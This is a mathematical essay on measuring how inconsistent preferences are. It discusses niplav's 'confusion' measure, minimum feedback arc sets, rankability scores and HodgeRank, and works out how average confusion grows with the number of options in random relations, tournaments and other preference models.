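Every tournament on n options contains a set of at least about log₂ n options whose preferences are consistent. To find one, we pick an option that beats at least half of the others, discard everything it does not beat, and repeat with what remains. Each pick beats all the later ones. Since each step keeps about half of the remaining options, we can make at least 7 picks from 100 options and 14 from 10,000.

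The largest consistently ordered set in a random tournament is about twice that size. A particular ranking of k options is correct only if all k(k−1)/2 coin flips between them match it. The average number of consistently ordered sets of size k is therefore n(n−1)…(n−k+1)/2^(k(k−1)/2), which drops below 1 when k reaches roughly 2·log₂ n. With 100 options, there are on average 147 such sets of size 13 and 1.6 of size 14, and the chance of any of size 15 is below 1%. With 10,000 options, the chance of a set of 28 is below 2%.

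To become consistent by removing options, an agent with coin-flip preferences over 100 options would thus almost always have to give up at least 86 of them, and with 10,000 options it would keep fewer than three in a thousand. As options are added, the largest consistent set grows slowly but its share of all the options shrinks, so random preferences become less coherent on this measure too.

### Why exact distances are hard to compute

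Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Karp's result concerned directed graphs in general, so the problem might still have been easier for tournaments. Ailon, Charikar and Newman showed that it is also hard for tournaments, but their proof relied on randomised reductions. Alon removed that reliance in *Ranking tournaments*, settling a conjecture of Bang-Jensen and Thomassen.

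Deciding whether a particular option comes first in some closest order is harder still. Lampis (2022), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, proves that this problem is as hard as any that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit a batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. One must find an order with the option on top and also show that no other order has fewer contradictions. The result holds even for tournaments produced by the majority votes of seven people, each with a consistent ranking.

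These worst-case results mean that no known fast method works for every tournament, but they do not prove that random tournaments are hard. The recursion from the small cases is much faster than trying every order, because it stores the distance of each subset of the options and reuses it. With 20 options there are about a million subsets, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but with 30 options there are more than a billion subsets.

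Computing exact averages over all tournaments becomes impractical at much smaller numbers of options. There are about 268 million tournaments on eight options and 3.5 × 10^13 on ten. Grouping tournaments that differ only by a renaming of the options, and weighting each group by its frequency, extends the range a little. Yuster counts 6,880 such groups on eight options and 191,536 on nine. Beyond that, an experimenter has to sample tournaments at random, and with more than a few dozen options usually has to approximate the distances too.

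Ranking options by their number of wins is a natural way to approximate the closest order. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that this ranking contradicts at most five times as many arrows as the closest order, and that for some tournaments the ratio comes arbitrarily close to five. It does far better on large random tournaments. With 10,000 options, the bounds in the table imply that it contradicts on average at most about 5% more arrows than the closest order.

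This comparison makes the method look better than it is, however, because any order contradicts only about half of the arrows. A stricter test is the share of the possible gain over half that the method achieves. With 10,000 options, ranking by wins gains about 282,000 arrows on average, while the lower bound on the distance allows a gain of up to 1.5 million. The method might therefore achieve less than a fifth of the possible gain.

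Kunisky and colleagues raise the same objection to a known algorithm that can get within any chosen percentage of the maximum number of agreements. With 10,000 options, a 1% error is about 250,000 arrows, nearly as much as the whole gain from ranking by wins. They also prove that ranking by wins achieves almost all of the possible gain when each arrow follows a hidden ranking with a probability that exceeds one half by much more than 1/√n. Purely random preferences do not meet this condition, so for them an approximate method gives only an upper bound on the reversal distance.

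## What does "confusion" measure?

Often several consistent orders attain the reversal distance, and they may disagree about which option is best. Confusion is the number of these closest orders. niplav measures closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of arrows we must add or remove to turn the preference relation into a given consistent order.

Each edit changes one arrow, so the edit distance is the number of arrows that appear in the relation or the order but not both. We can count these pair by pair. Suppose the order ranks x above y, so it has an arrow from x to y and none back.

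| Arrows between x and y in the relation | Edits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| x to y only | none | 0 |
| y to x only | remove one arrow, add one | 2 |
| both | remove one arrow | 1 |
| neither | add one arrow | 1 |

A neutral pair costs 1 whichever of its two options the order ranks higher. The neutral pairs therefore add the same amount to the distance of every order:

edit distance = number of neutral pairs + 2 × number of strict preferences contradicted.

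Only the contradictions differ from one order to another, so the orders with the smallest edit distance are exactly those that attain the reversal distance.

In an early draft, niplav asked whether adding information to a preference is a larger change than removing it. The answer doesn't affect confusion. Suppose adding an arrow has weight α and removing one has weight β. Every order's distance then includes α for each gap and β for each indifference, plus α + β for each preference the order contradicts, so only the contradictions determine which orders are closest.

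### Two ways to find the closest orders

niplav gives two algorithms. One goes through all n! orders, computes the edit distance of each and keeps those with the lowest. The other, called "stepwise", starts from the conflicts. It finds every minimum feedback arc set, removes each of these sets in turn and lists all the orders that agree with the remaining arrows.

niplav proves that the two algorithms always return the same orders. To see why, take any order and collect the arrows that run against it. Removing them leaves no cycle, because every other arrow runs down the ranking. The collection has one arrow for each contradicted strict preference and one for each case of indifference. The number of indifferent pairs is fixed, so the collection is as small as possible exactly when the order is a closest one. Every closest order therefore turns up in the stepwise list.

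The reverse also holds. Suppose we remove a minimum set of arrows, and an order agrees with all the arrows that remain. Then only removed arrows can run against that order. Every removed arrow must run against it, because otherwise removing a smaller set would have been enough. The order is therefore a closest one.

Each order has only one set of arrows running against it, so it appears in the stepwise list only once. We can therefore compute confusion by adding up the compatible orders for each minimum set. In niplav's example with seven options, the agent prefers a to b and c to d, and also has a loop in which it prefers b to c, c to e, e to f, f to g and g to b. Removing any one preference in the loop breaks it.

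| Preference removed | Orders compatible with the rest |
|---|---|
| b over c | 29 |
| c over e | 4 |
| e over f | 6 |
| f over g | 6 |
| g over b | 4 |
| Total | 49 |

If we remove the preference for g over b, the order must begin a, b, c. Then e, f and g follow in that sequence, and d can go in any of four places among them, which leaves 4 orders. If we remove the preference for b over c instead, the loop becomes the chain c, e, f, g, b. Option a only has to come before b, and d only has to come after c, which leaves 29 orders. An agent without the preference for g over b would have no loop, and its confusion would be 4 instead of 49.

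### Ambiguity and conflict

The loop raised confusion because there were many ways to break it. Conflict does not always raise confusion, which can also be high without any conflict. The table below shows the possibilities for three options, leaving out those we can get from the ones shown by renaming the options or reversing every arrow. Any pair not listed is neutral.

| Strict preferences | Reversals needed | Confusion |
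|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 |
| a over b | 0 | 3 |
| a over b, a over c | 0 | 2 |
| a over b, b over c | 0 | 1 |
| a over b, b over c, a over c | 0 | 1 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 1 | 3 |

The cycle has the same confusion as a single preference. Dropping any one of the cycle's three preferences leaves a chain that fixes the order, so there are three repairs, each giving a different order. An agent whose only preference is a over b has nothing to repair, but c can go first, in the middle or last, so there are again three possible orders.

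With four options, preferences can run in a cycle through every option and still have a confusion of 1. An example, which niplav also uses, is the earlier tournament in which d beats a and every other arrow runs alphabetically. Its two cyclic triples share only the arrow from d to a, so no other single reversal repairs it. (niplav's draft describes this as a distance of 1, but removing the arrow and adding its opposite makes 2 under the later definition.)

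For a similar case with five options, take the alphabetical order again, but let d beat a and e beat b. Four of the ten triples are now cyclic, one short of the maximum. The agent needs two reversals, and the only pair that works is the two arrows we turned round, so the confusion is again 1.

Confusion can also be high when few preferences need reversing. Suppose an agent has 30 options in ten groups of three. Its preferences form a cycle within each group, and it prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one. niplav proves that when every option in one set beats every option in another, all closest orders keep the first set above the second. We can therefore repair each group separately, in three ways, so the confusion is 3^10, or 59,049. The agent has to reverse only 10 of its 435 preferences to become consistent.

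Confusion thus measures how ambiguous the best repair is. It is a poor guide to how much repair the preferences need.

### Is silence a kind of confusion?

"Confusion" is a misleading name when an agent has no strict preferences. Such an agent has confusion n!, because no ordering of the options contradicts its preferences. It may never have thought about the options, or may have compared them all and found them equally good. Someone who is indifferent between five brands of water meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, yet her confusion is 120, the maximum for five options.

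A reasonable reply is that niplav wants the repair to end in a full ranking, which has to settle the neutral pairs as well as the cycles. If we can ask the agent yes-or-no questions, picking out one of p closest orders takes at least log₂ p questions in the worst case. That is at least 6 questions for the seven-option agent with 49 closest orders, and at least 13 for an agent with no preferences among seven options. On this reading, confusion measures how much remains undecided once we have chosen to make as few reversals as possible, regardless of the cause.

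I find this convincing only where someone needs the whole ranking. An agent who prefers a to each of four other options, and has no other preferences, has confusion 24, but anyone choosing on its behalf knows to pick a. In the seven-option example, however, the closest orders disagree about which option is best. Option c comes first in 24 of the 49, a in 15, and e, f or g in the other ten. For such cases niplav suggests treating the closest orders like voters in an election, or like rival moral theories when one is unsure which is right.

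Some missing preferences also have no effect on confusion. If an agent prefers a to b and b to c but has never compared a with c, only one order fits. Two neighbours in a closest order can swap places without changing the edit distance if they are a neutral pair, so a relation has confusion 1 only if each option in its closest order is strictly preferred to the next. Preferences between options further apart can be missing without raising confusion, although each gap still adds 1 to the edit distance.

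Other ranking methods allow ties, so they don't have to treat indifference as an open question. *Tiers for peers* (2019) describes an algorithm that sorts options into levels. When there are no arrows, every assignment of levels is equally good, and the algorithm chooses the one with the lowest levels, which puts all the options on the same level. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) extends Slater's method to preferences with ties by dividing the options into groups, using as few reversals as possible. If every pair is strict, each group contains one option and the method is the same as Slater's.

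### Rankability

The number that niplav named confusion had already appeared in research on ranking sports teams. Paul Anderson, Timothy Chartier and Amy Langville introduced "rankability" in 2019 as a check to make before ranking data, since a ranking method will produce an answer even when the data do not support one. Anderson, Pedings-Behling and colleagues (2019, *IGARDS Technical Report November 2019*) looked at seventeen seasons of American college football across 24 conferences and counted only one season in which the results formed a consistent order.

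Their measure for data without scores consists of k, the smallest number of links we must add or remove to reach a consistent order, and p, the number of consistent orders we can reach with k changes. So k is niplav's smallest edit distance and p is confusion, except that niplav's self-arrows add to the distance but not to the number of closest orders. *On the Graph Laplacian and the Rankability of Data* (2019) gives the same definition.

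One example in the technical report has four items and a single link, from item 1 to item 4. The other five pairs are neutral, so k is 5. The report gives p as 6, but by its own definition p should be 12, because half of the 24 orders put item 1 above item 4.

Anderson and colleagues combine the two parts into a score:

r = 1 − kp / (k_max · p_max),

where k_max is n(n−1)/2 and p_max is n!. A consistent order scores 1, and a relation with no strict pairs scores 0.

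Reporting k beside p doesn't fix the weakness of confusion, because k rises with the number of reversals but also counts every neutral pair. With three options, a cycle needs one reversal, which takes two edits. A relation whose only preference is a over b has two neutral pairs, which also take two edits. Both relations have k = 2 and p = 3, so both score 2/3.

With more options, the score depends mostly on p, because n! is so large. The tournament on five options in which every option wins twice has a reversal distance of 3, the longest possible for five options. It has five closest orders, so k = 6, p = 5 and r = 0.975. An agent with a single preference among five options has k = 9 and p = 60, which gives r = 0.55. By this score, the agent with the most conflict is close to perfectly rankable. A high r therefore shows that few orders tie for best, but it is only weak evidence that the best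 order fits well.

Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj (2021) replace both parts in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*. They replace k with the degree of linearity, which is the largest share of the arrows that any order agrees with. A single preference scores 100% and a cyclic triple 67%, so this measure distinguishes the two cases that can't be told apart using r. Indifference still lowers the score, because any order agrees with only one of two opposite arrows. Someone who is indifferent between all the options scores 50%, the lowest possible value.

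Instead of p, Cameron and colleagues measure the largest number of pairs of options on which any two of the closest orders disagree. This avoids listing every closest order, and it can distinguish agents with the same confusion. Suppose an agent ranks a, b, c and d alphabetically, while e beats a and b but loses to c and d. There are two closest orders, one with e at the top and one with e at the bottom, and they disagree on four pairs. Another agent ranks all five options but is indifferent between the last two. It also has two closest orders, but they disagree on only one pair. Both agents have confusion 2, but only the first leaves open whether e is the best option or the worst.

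### HodgeRank

niplav also considers a method that returns a single ranking. HodgeRank, due to Jiang and colleagues, gives each option a number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the arrows as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. Sorting the options by these numbers gives one ranking, with a tie wherever two numbers are equal. The calculation takes a number of steps proportional to n³, whereas finding a closest order is NP-hard.

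For a tournament, the least-squares solution gives each option its wins minus its losses, divided by n, so HodgeRank ranks the options by their number of wins. In the four-option tournament where d beats a, the options a and b each win twice and c and d each win once, so HodgeRank ties a with b and c with d. The only closest order, by contrast, is a, b, c, d. In a cyclic triple, every option wins once, so HodgeRank ties all three and there is no need to choose between three repairs.

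HodgeRank returns a single output, but much of the ambiguity remains in its ties. For a relation without arrows, it ties every option, and niplav points out that all n! orders without ties are compatible with that result. HodgeRank gives one answer quickly if ties are acceptable, but requiring a ranking without ties can leave a list of orders, which may be longer than the list of closest orders.

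niplav compared the two methods by how well they preserve the parts of a preference that are already consistent. These parts are sets of options over which the agent has a consistent order and to which no further option can be added without spoiling it. Over all relations on five options, the closest orders preserve 96.9% of these parts on average, and HodgeRank preserves 93.2%. In random samples with seven options the figures are 93.2% and 83.1%. With three options HodgeRank does slightly better, at 100% against 99.5%, but only because niplav counts a preference as preserved when HodgeRank turns it into a tie. A method that tied every option would get full marks on this test.

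### The largest number of closest orders in a tournament

In a tournament every pair is strict, so confusion comes only from conflict, not from silence. There are then far fewer closest orders. Across every kind of tournament on four and five options, the maximum is 3 closest orders for four options, the same as for three, and 5 for five options. The tournament in which each of the five options wins twice has 5 closest orders, one starting with each option.

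Larger tournaments can have many more closest orders, as the ten groups of three showed. Nesting cycles inside cycles gives even more. Suppose nine options are split into three groups, A, B and C, each a cyclic triple, and all of A beats all of B, all of B beats all of C, and all of C beats all of A. Lampis uses a lemma of Conitzer which implies that some closest order keeps each group together. We can then break the large cycle in three ways and each small one in three ways, which gives at least 3 × 27 = 81 closest orders. If the groups were stacked one above another instead, there would be only 27. Repeating the nesting gives a tournament on n options with at least 3^((n−1)/2) closest orders whenever n is a power of 3. For 27 options this is about 1.6 million.

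A tournament can't have more closest orders than Hamiltonian paths, which are sequences through all the options in which each option beats the next. Every closest order is such a path, because if some option lost to the one just below it, swapping the two would remove a contradiction and leave every other comparison as it was. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* (2000) therefore uses the largest possible number of Hamiltonian paths as its upper bound on the number of closest orders.

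A given order is a Hamiltonian path in a uniform random tournament if the preferences in all n−1 of its adjacent pairs match the order. This has probability 1/2^(n−1), so the average number of paths is n!/2^(n−1). Alon proved in 1990 that the number of paths in any tournament is at most this average times a constant multiple of n^(3/2). The share of the n! orders that can tie for closest to a tournament therefore falls towards zero as options are added, and only relations with neutral pairs can have a confusion close to n!.

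The upper bound is probably far too high, since most Hamiltonian paths are not closest orders. The four-option tournament where d beats a has five Hamiltonian paths but only one closest order. The five-option tournament with equal wins has 15 paths and five closest orders. For 27 options, the bound is above 10^20, while nested cycles guarantee 1.6 million closest orders.

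## Does average confusion rise or fall as options are added?

Average confusion rises as options are added, at least up to seven. niplav computed the number of closest orders for every relation on up to five options, and for random samples of relations on six and seven.

| Options | Average confusion | Share with a single closest order | Relations examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | all |
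| 2 | 1.5 | 50% | all |
| 3 | 2.625 | 28.1% | all |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16.4% | all |
| 5 | 9.43 | 9.9% | all |
| 6 | 18.14 | 6.2% | sample of 90,927 |
| 7 | 36.41 | 3.6% | sample of 1,580 |

From four options onwards, each new option nearly doubles average confusion. The sample for seven options is small but large enough to show the rise, because even if the standard deviation of confusion were three times the average, the standard error would be less than 3. The share with a single closest order is less certain because it is based on 57 relations, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 4.5%.

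niplav had thought a steady fall the most likely outcome. The first results already went against that forecast, although they were wrong in detail. The draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, has averages of 1.875, 3.94, 9.39, 21.15 and 39.89 for two to six options. The first of these is easy to check. With two options, half of all relations have a strict pair and so a single closest order, and the other half have two, which makes the average 1.5. The draft counted only 2 of the 16 relations on two options (self-arrows included) as having a single closest order, when the correct number is 8. It relied on a general routine for comparing graphs, and the revised notes of niplav (2022) compare the two sets of arrows directly. The old routine was probably at fault.

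### Three options by hand

Three options form three pairs, each strict with probability 1/2. The chances of zero, one, two and three strict pairs are therefore 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

With three options, confusion is 6 when there are no strict pairs and 3 when there is one, as the earlier table shows. Two strict pairs form a chain half the time, with a confusion of 1. Otherwise one option beats both others or loses to both, with a confusion of 2, so the average is 1.5. With three strict pairs, three quarters of the relations are consistent orders with a confusion of 1, and one quarter are cycles with a confusion of 3, so the average is again 1.5.

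The overall average is (1 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5)/8 = 21/8, or 2.625, as in the table.

In this calculation, confusion falls as the number of strict pairs rises from zero to two, then stays the same at three. The third strict pair settles some orders that were open but also creates cycles, and for three options these effects cancel exactly.

### Average confusion as a probability

We can write average confusion in a simpler form. Fix one order of the options, for example the alphabetical one, and let q be the probability that it is among the closest orders of a random relation. Renaming the options turns any order into any other and leaves the random model unchanged, so q is the same for all n! orders. Confusion counts the orders that are among the closest, and the average of a count is the sum of the separate probabilities. Therefore

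average confusion = n! × q.

| Options | Number of orders | q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 720 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.7% |

The probability q cannot rise when we add an option. If the alphabetical order is closest for a relation on n+1 options, it is also closest for the first n of them. Otherwise we could rearrange those n options among themselves, leave the last one where it is, and contradict fewer preferences overall.

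As n grows, q falls to zero quickly, because a closest order never contradicts the preference between two neighbouring options. Each of the n−1 neighbouring pairs meets this condition with probability 3/4, and the pairs depend on different coins, so q is at most (3/4)^(n−1).

Average confusion therefore rises as options are added, but it falls as a share of n!, its maximum. An agent with seven options has about 36 closest orders on average, which is less than 1% of the 5,040 possible orders. The count is the relevant figure for someone who has to choose one closest order, while the share shows how much the preferences narrow down the possible rankings.

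Average confusion rises whenever the number of orders grows by a larger factor than q shrinks. Going from six options to seven multiplies the number of orders by 7 and divides q by about 3.5, so the average roughly doubles.

The same reasoning applies to relations with a single closest order. niplav counted these relations and found no matching sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. If we leave out self-arrows and divide these counts by n!, we get the number of relations for which the alphabetical order is the only closest one: 1, 1, 3, 28 and 861 for one to five options. There are 3 for three options because a must beat b and b must beat c, while the pair a and c can have an arrow from a to c, arrows both ways or none. An arrow only from c to a is ruled out because it would complete a cycle.

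### How much of the confusion comes from gaps?

Half of all pairs in a uniform random relation are neutral, so average confusion reflects both missing and conflicting opinions. One way to separate the two is to look only at relations whose strict preferences all fit some order. For such a relation, confusion is the number of orders that fit all its strict preferences.

A given order contradicts no preference in a relation if every pair is either neutral or strict in the same direction as the order. Each pair does so with probability 3/4, so the average number of such orders is n! × (3/4)^(n(n−1)/2). Relations with a conflict have no such orders, so this average is the part of average confusion that comes from relations without conflict.

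| Options | Average confusion | Part from relations without conflict | Part from relations with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.53 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4.91 | 4.27 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.76 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 18.14 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| 7 | 36.41 | 11.99 | 24.42 |

With three or four options, nearly all of the confusion comes from agents who lack some preferences but could keep all the ones they have. With seven options, two thirds of it comes from agents who have to reverse at least one preference. The part of average confusion that comes from relations without conflict peaks at 12.8 with eight options, then falls towards zero because these relations become too rare to matter. If average confusion keeps growing, the growth must come from relations with conflict.

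Those relations still have many neutral pairs, however. To remove the neutral pairs altogether, we have to look at uniform random tournaments.

### Average confusion in tournaments

The formula n! × q also holds for tournaments, and it lets us work out small cases by hand. We start from the alphabetical order, reverse each possible set of its arrows in turn, and check whether the alphabetical order is still among the orders closest to the resulting tournament. The fraction of tournaments that pass is q.

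With five options there are ten arrows. Reversing none of them passes. Reversing one passes if its two options are not neighbours, which allows 6 arrows. These 6 arrows form 15 pairs, of which 9 pass. For example, reversing the arrows from a to c and from c to e passes because it creates the cyclic triples a, b, c and c, d, e, which share no arrow. Any repair therefore takes at least two reversals, so the alphabetical order is as close as any. Reversing the arrows from a to c and from b to d does not pass, because both of the resulting cycles include the arrow from b to c. Reversing that one arrow repairs both cycles and gives the closest order, c, a, d, b, e. One set of three arrows passes, producing the tournament in which every option wins twice. The total is 1 + 6 + 9 + 1 = 17 sets, so the average confusion is 120 × 17/1,024, or 1.99.

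The same count for six options gives 1, 10, 36, 46 and 15 sets of zero to four arrows, for a total of 108.

| Options | Tournaments | Tournaments to which a given order is closest | Average confusion, tournaments | Average confusion, all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 17 | 1.99 | 9.43 |
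| 6 | 32,768 | 108 | 2.37 | 18.14 |

For an agent with an opinion about every pair, average confusion rises much more slowly, and not with every added option. It is the same for four options as for three. Of the 40 tournaments on four options that contain a cycle, 16 have a cyclic triple with the fourth option above or below all three, and these still have three closest orders. In the other 24, the fourth option is also in a cycle, and the agent's preferences about it leave only one closest order.

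With six options, conflict alone leaves an agent with between two and three equally good repairs on average. The average across all relations is 18, mostly because of neutral pairs, although relations that contain a conflict contribute almost half of it.

The tournament averages rise from 1 to 2.37 over six options, but the series is too short to show whether they would keep growing steadily or slowly approach a limit as more options are added.

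### Why the average nearly doubles

Swapping a neutral pair of neighbours in a closest order gives another closest order. If m such pairs have no option in common, we can swap each one independently, which gives at least 2^m closest orders. A closest order with 2m neutral pairs of neighbours contains at least m with no option in common, because we can take every second pair.

We can also rotate three consecutive options that form a cycle without changing the number of contradicted preferences, because each rotation contradicts one of their three preferences and leaves every other comparison as it was. This is the simplest source of ties in a tournament, which has no neutral pairs to swap.

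Over the sizes we can count exactly, both kinds of freedom become more common as options are added. If we pair every relation with each of its closest orders, the average number of neutral neighbours in an order is 0.67 for two options, 1.29 for three and 1.87 for four. If we do the same for tournaments, the average number of places where three consecutive options form a cycle is 0.5 for three and four options, 0.59 for five and 0.67 for six.

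A separate estimate explains why the growth factor is close to two. Suppose we have a ranking of n options and want to insert a new option where it contradicts the fewest preferences. We start it at the top and move it down one place at a time. When it passes an old option, the number of contradictions rises by one if the agent prefers the new option, falls by one if the agent prefers the old option, and stays the same if the pair is neutral. The count follows a random walk that stays level half the time. The best places for the new option are where the walk is lowest, and there are often several because of the level steps.

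For a walk of n steps, the average number of lowest points is 4 × (1 − 2·C(2n+4, n+2)/4^(n+2)), where C(2n+4, n+2) is the number of ways to choose n+2 things from 2n+4. In a tournament the walk never stays level, so adjacent points cannot tie and the average is lower.

| Options already ranked | Best places, all relations | Actual growth in confusion | Best places, tournaments | Actual growth in confusion |
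|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 2.43 | 2.01 | 1.45 | – |

The estimate is exact for the second option, since the ranking of a single option cannot change. After that, it is too high for relations in general, and the error grows. The estimate ignores two ways a new option can change which orders are closest. If an agent has several closest orders, the new option may fit into some of them with fewer contradictions than into others, so the others are no longer closest. The new option may also add so few contradictions to a slightly worse order that this order becomes the closest.

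For long rankings, the average number of best places approaches 4 for relations and 2 for tournaments. These limits do not reliably predict the long-run growth factors of confusion, because the estimate ignores effects that probably become more important as the number of near-ties grows. The data are also compatible with a growth factor that stays near 2, and the sample for seven options is too small to show whether the factor has passed 2.

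### Does the average grow without limit?

niplav conjectures that the average confusion of all relations on n options goes to infinity as n grows, and reports trying and failing to prove it. There appears to be no published proof since.

The argument from neutral neighbours would prove the conjecture if we could show that, for any number m, almost every sufficiently large relation has a closest order with at least 2m neutral pairs of neighbours. Almost every such relation would then have at least 2^m closest orders, so the average would grow without bound as options are added.

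In an order chosen in advance, about half of all neighbours should be neutral, because half of all pairs are. But a closest order is the best of n! candidates, and the selection may favour orders whose neighbours are strict pairs. A given order has all of its neighbours strictly preferred in the right direction with probability 1/4^(n−1), so the average number of such orders is n!/4^(n−1). This is about 14 for ten options and almost nine million for twenty. Simple counting therefore cannot rule out that the closest orders of large relations come mainly from this group.

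The exact figures for small cases give some reason for optimism. In closest orders, the share of neighbours that are neutral falls slowly, from 67% for two options to 64% for three and 62% for four. The number of neutral neighbours stops growing only if this share eventually falls about as fast as 1/n, and the figures show no sign of that. Still, three figures for lists of two to four options are weak evidence about lists of a thousand.

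### A partial result

The same idea of neutral neighbours also proves a weaker statement, that average confusion is always at least 2n−1 times the share of relations with a single closest order.

To prove this, we take a relation with a single closest order. All n−1 pairs of neighbours in the order must be strict. We choose one of these pairs, x above y, and make it neutral by deleting its arrow or adding the opposite one. The order is still among the closest, but it now ties with the order that swaps x and y.

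Any other order that ranks x above y is as far from the new relation as it was from the old one, so the original order is the only closest one with x above y. x and y must therefore be the only neutral neighbours in the original order, because swapping another neutral pair of neighbours would give a second closest order with x above y.

We can therefore recover the starting relation from the new relation and the original order by finding the order's one neutral pair of neighbours and restoring the arrow between them. No two starting points can lead to the same result, so each relation with a single closest order produces 2(n−1) different combinations of a relation and one of its closest orders. Adding the combination we started from makes 2n−1. Average confusion is the total number of such combinations divided by the number of relations, which gives the bound.

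With two options the bound is exact, since 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With five options it guarantees an average of only 0.89, compared with the true 9.43, so it is not useful for small cases. It does rule out one way the conjecture could fail. Average confusion cannot stay below a fixed limit as options are added while a constant share of relations, however small, have a single closest order. That share would have to fall to zero at least as fast as 1/n.

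The bound does not rule out that most large relations have, say, between two and fifty closest orders. Ruling that out would require a similar argument for relations that already have several closest orders. The proof does not carry over directly, because making a pair neutral can break a tie between closest orders. If one of them contradicts the removed preference, it gains an advantage of one contradiction over those that agree with the preference, which are then no longer among the closest.

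This partial argument does not work for tournaments, because it creates neutral pairs, which tournaments do not allow. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* bounds the largest number of closest orders, but this maximum can become very large while the average stays small, if tournaments with many closest orders are rare enough. The average number of closest orders cannot exceed the average number of Hamiltonian paths, n!/2^(n−1), but for six options this bound is 22.5, nearly ten times the true value.

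Ties for the best ranking are also common in real ranking problems, even when the comparisons carry much more information than a coin flip. *Developing a Ranking Problem Library (RPLIB) from a data-oriented perspective* (2022) discusses a standard collection of test problems that includes 50 tables of trade between industries. The collection stores one optimal ranking for each table, but 98% of the tables have more than one. We cannot use these tables to learn how average confusion changes with the number of options, because they are far from random and their entries are amounts instead of simple arrows.

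## Does the answer change if other things are treated as equally likely?

Cycles are so common in uniform random relations and uniform random tournaments because the agent's opinion about each pair of options is independent of its opinions about the others. Cycles become rarer, or disappear, if we treat something other than the outcomes of the separate comparisons as equally likely.

### Random utilities

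Suppose the agent gives each option a utility, a number for how good it is, and we draw these numbers independently from the same continuous distribution. Two options have the same utility with probability zero, so the utilities put the options in a consistent order. All n! orders are equally likely, because renaming the options makes no difference to the draw. Maassen and Bezembinder use this procedure to simulate voters in *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*.

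This agent has no cyclic triples, a reversal distance of 0 and a confusion of 1, however many options there are. Each of its comparisons is still a fair coin toss on its own, so someone who asks about only one pair cannot tell it from an agent with a uniform random tournament. The two agents differ when two pairs share an option. If a beats b, then a probably has a high utility, and the chance that it also beats c is 2/3, compared with 1/2 in a uniform random tournament.

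### Rankings with ties

We can also make every ranking that allows ties equally likely. The number of such rankings of n options, W(n), is 3 for two options (either one first, or a tie), 13 for three, 75 for four and 541 for five.

There are n choices for a single top option and W(n−1) ways to rank the rest. The chance that a ranking has a single top option is therefore n·W(n−1)/W(n), which is 66.7% for two options, 69.2% for three and 69.3% for four.

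To find the limit, we sort the rankings by the number j of options that tie for first place. We can choose these options in n!/(j!(n−j)!) ways and rank the others in W(n−j) ways. If we write w(n) for W(n)/n!, adding up over j gives

w(n) = w(n−1) + w(n−2)/2! + w(n−3)/3! + …

For large n, each new option multiplies w by almost the same factor. If we call this factor 1/r, then w(n−j) is about r^j·w(n), and dividing the equation by w(n) gives

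1 = r + r²/2! + r³/3! + … = e^r − 1.

So e^r = 2 and r = ln 2. The chance that exactly one option is at the top is w(n−1)/w(n), which is r, or about 69.3%. Cameron and Stark's *Random preorders* starts from a known formula for w(n) that justifies the constant factor, with an error that shrinks exponentially.

The same reasoning gives a probability of (ln 2)^j/j! that exactly j options share first place, which is 24% for two options, 5.6% for three and 1% for four. Cameron and Stark prove that the lower levels follow the same distribution, and that a ranking has about n/(2 ln 2) levels, or 72 for 100 options. Two given options tie with probability W(n−1)/W(n), since we can treat a tied pair as a single option. With 100 options, only about 34 of the 4,950 pairs are tied, whereas half of all pairs are neutral in a uniform random relation.

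These rankings have no cycles and need no reversals, but their average confusion still grows. Any consistent order fits 2^(n−1) rankings with ties, because each of its n−1 pairs of neighbours can be tied or separated. Average confusion is therefore n!·2^(n−1)/W(n). It is 1.85 for three options, 3.5 for five and 18 for ten, and for large n each added option raises it by about 39%. If indifference counts as incoherence, this agent becomes less coherent without limit as options are added.

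### Partial orders

In a strict partial order, preferences are transitive and have no cycles or ties, but the agent may leave pairs uncompared. If every such order is equally likely, preferences over a large number of options will almost certainly be far from a complete ranking. According to *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021), Kleitman and Rothschild proved that in almost all large partial orders the options fall into three layers, with about a quarter of them at the top, half in the middle and a quarter at the bottom. There is no chain of four options in which each is better than the next, and each option in an outer layer is comparable with about half of the middle layer.

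With 100 options, such an agent has 25 options at the top, 50 in the middle and 25 at the bottom. It can compare:

- about 625 of the 1,250 pairs between the top and the middle, and as many between the middle and the bottom
- practically all 625 pairs between the top and the bottom, because a given middle option links such a pair with probability 1/4, and the chance that none of the 50 does so is less than one in a million
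- none of the 1,825 pairs within a layer.

It can compare 1,875 of the 4,950 pairs in total, or 38%. If it has to choose one of the 100 options, its preferences rule out 75 but don't help it choose among the other 25. It has nothing to reverse, but its confusion is at least 25! × 50! × 25!, or about 10^115, because any order that lists the layers in turn fits its preferences.

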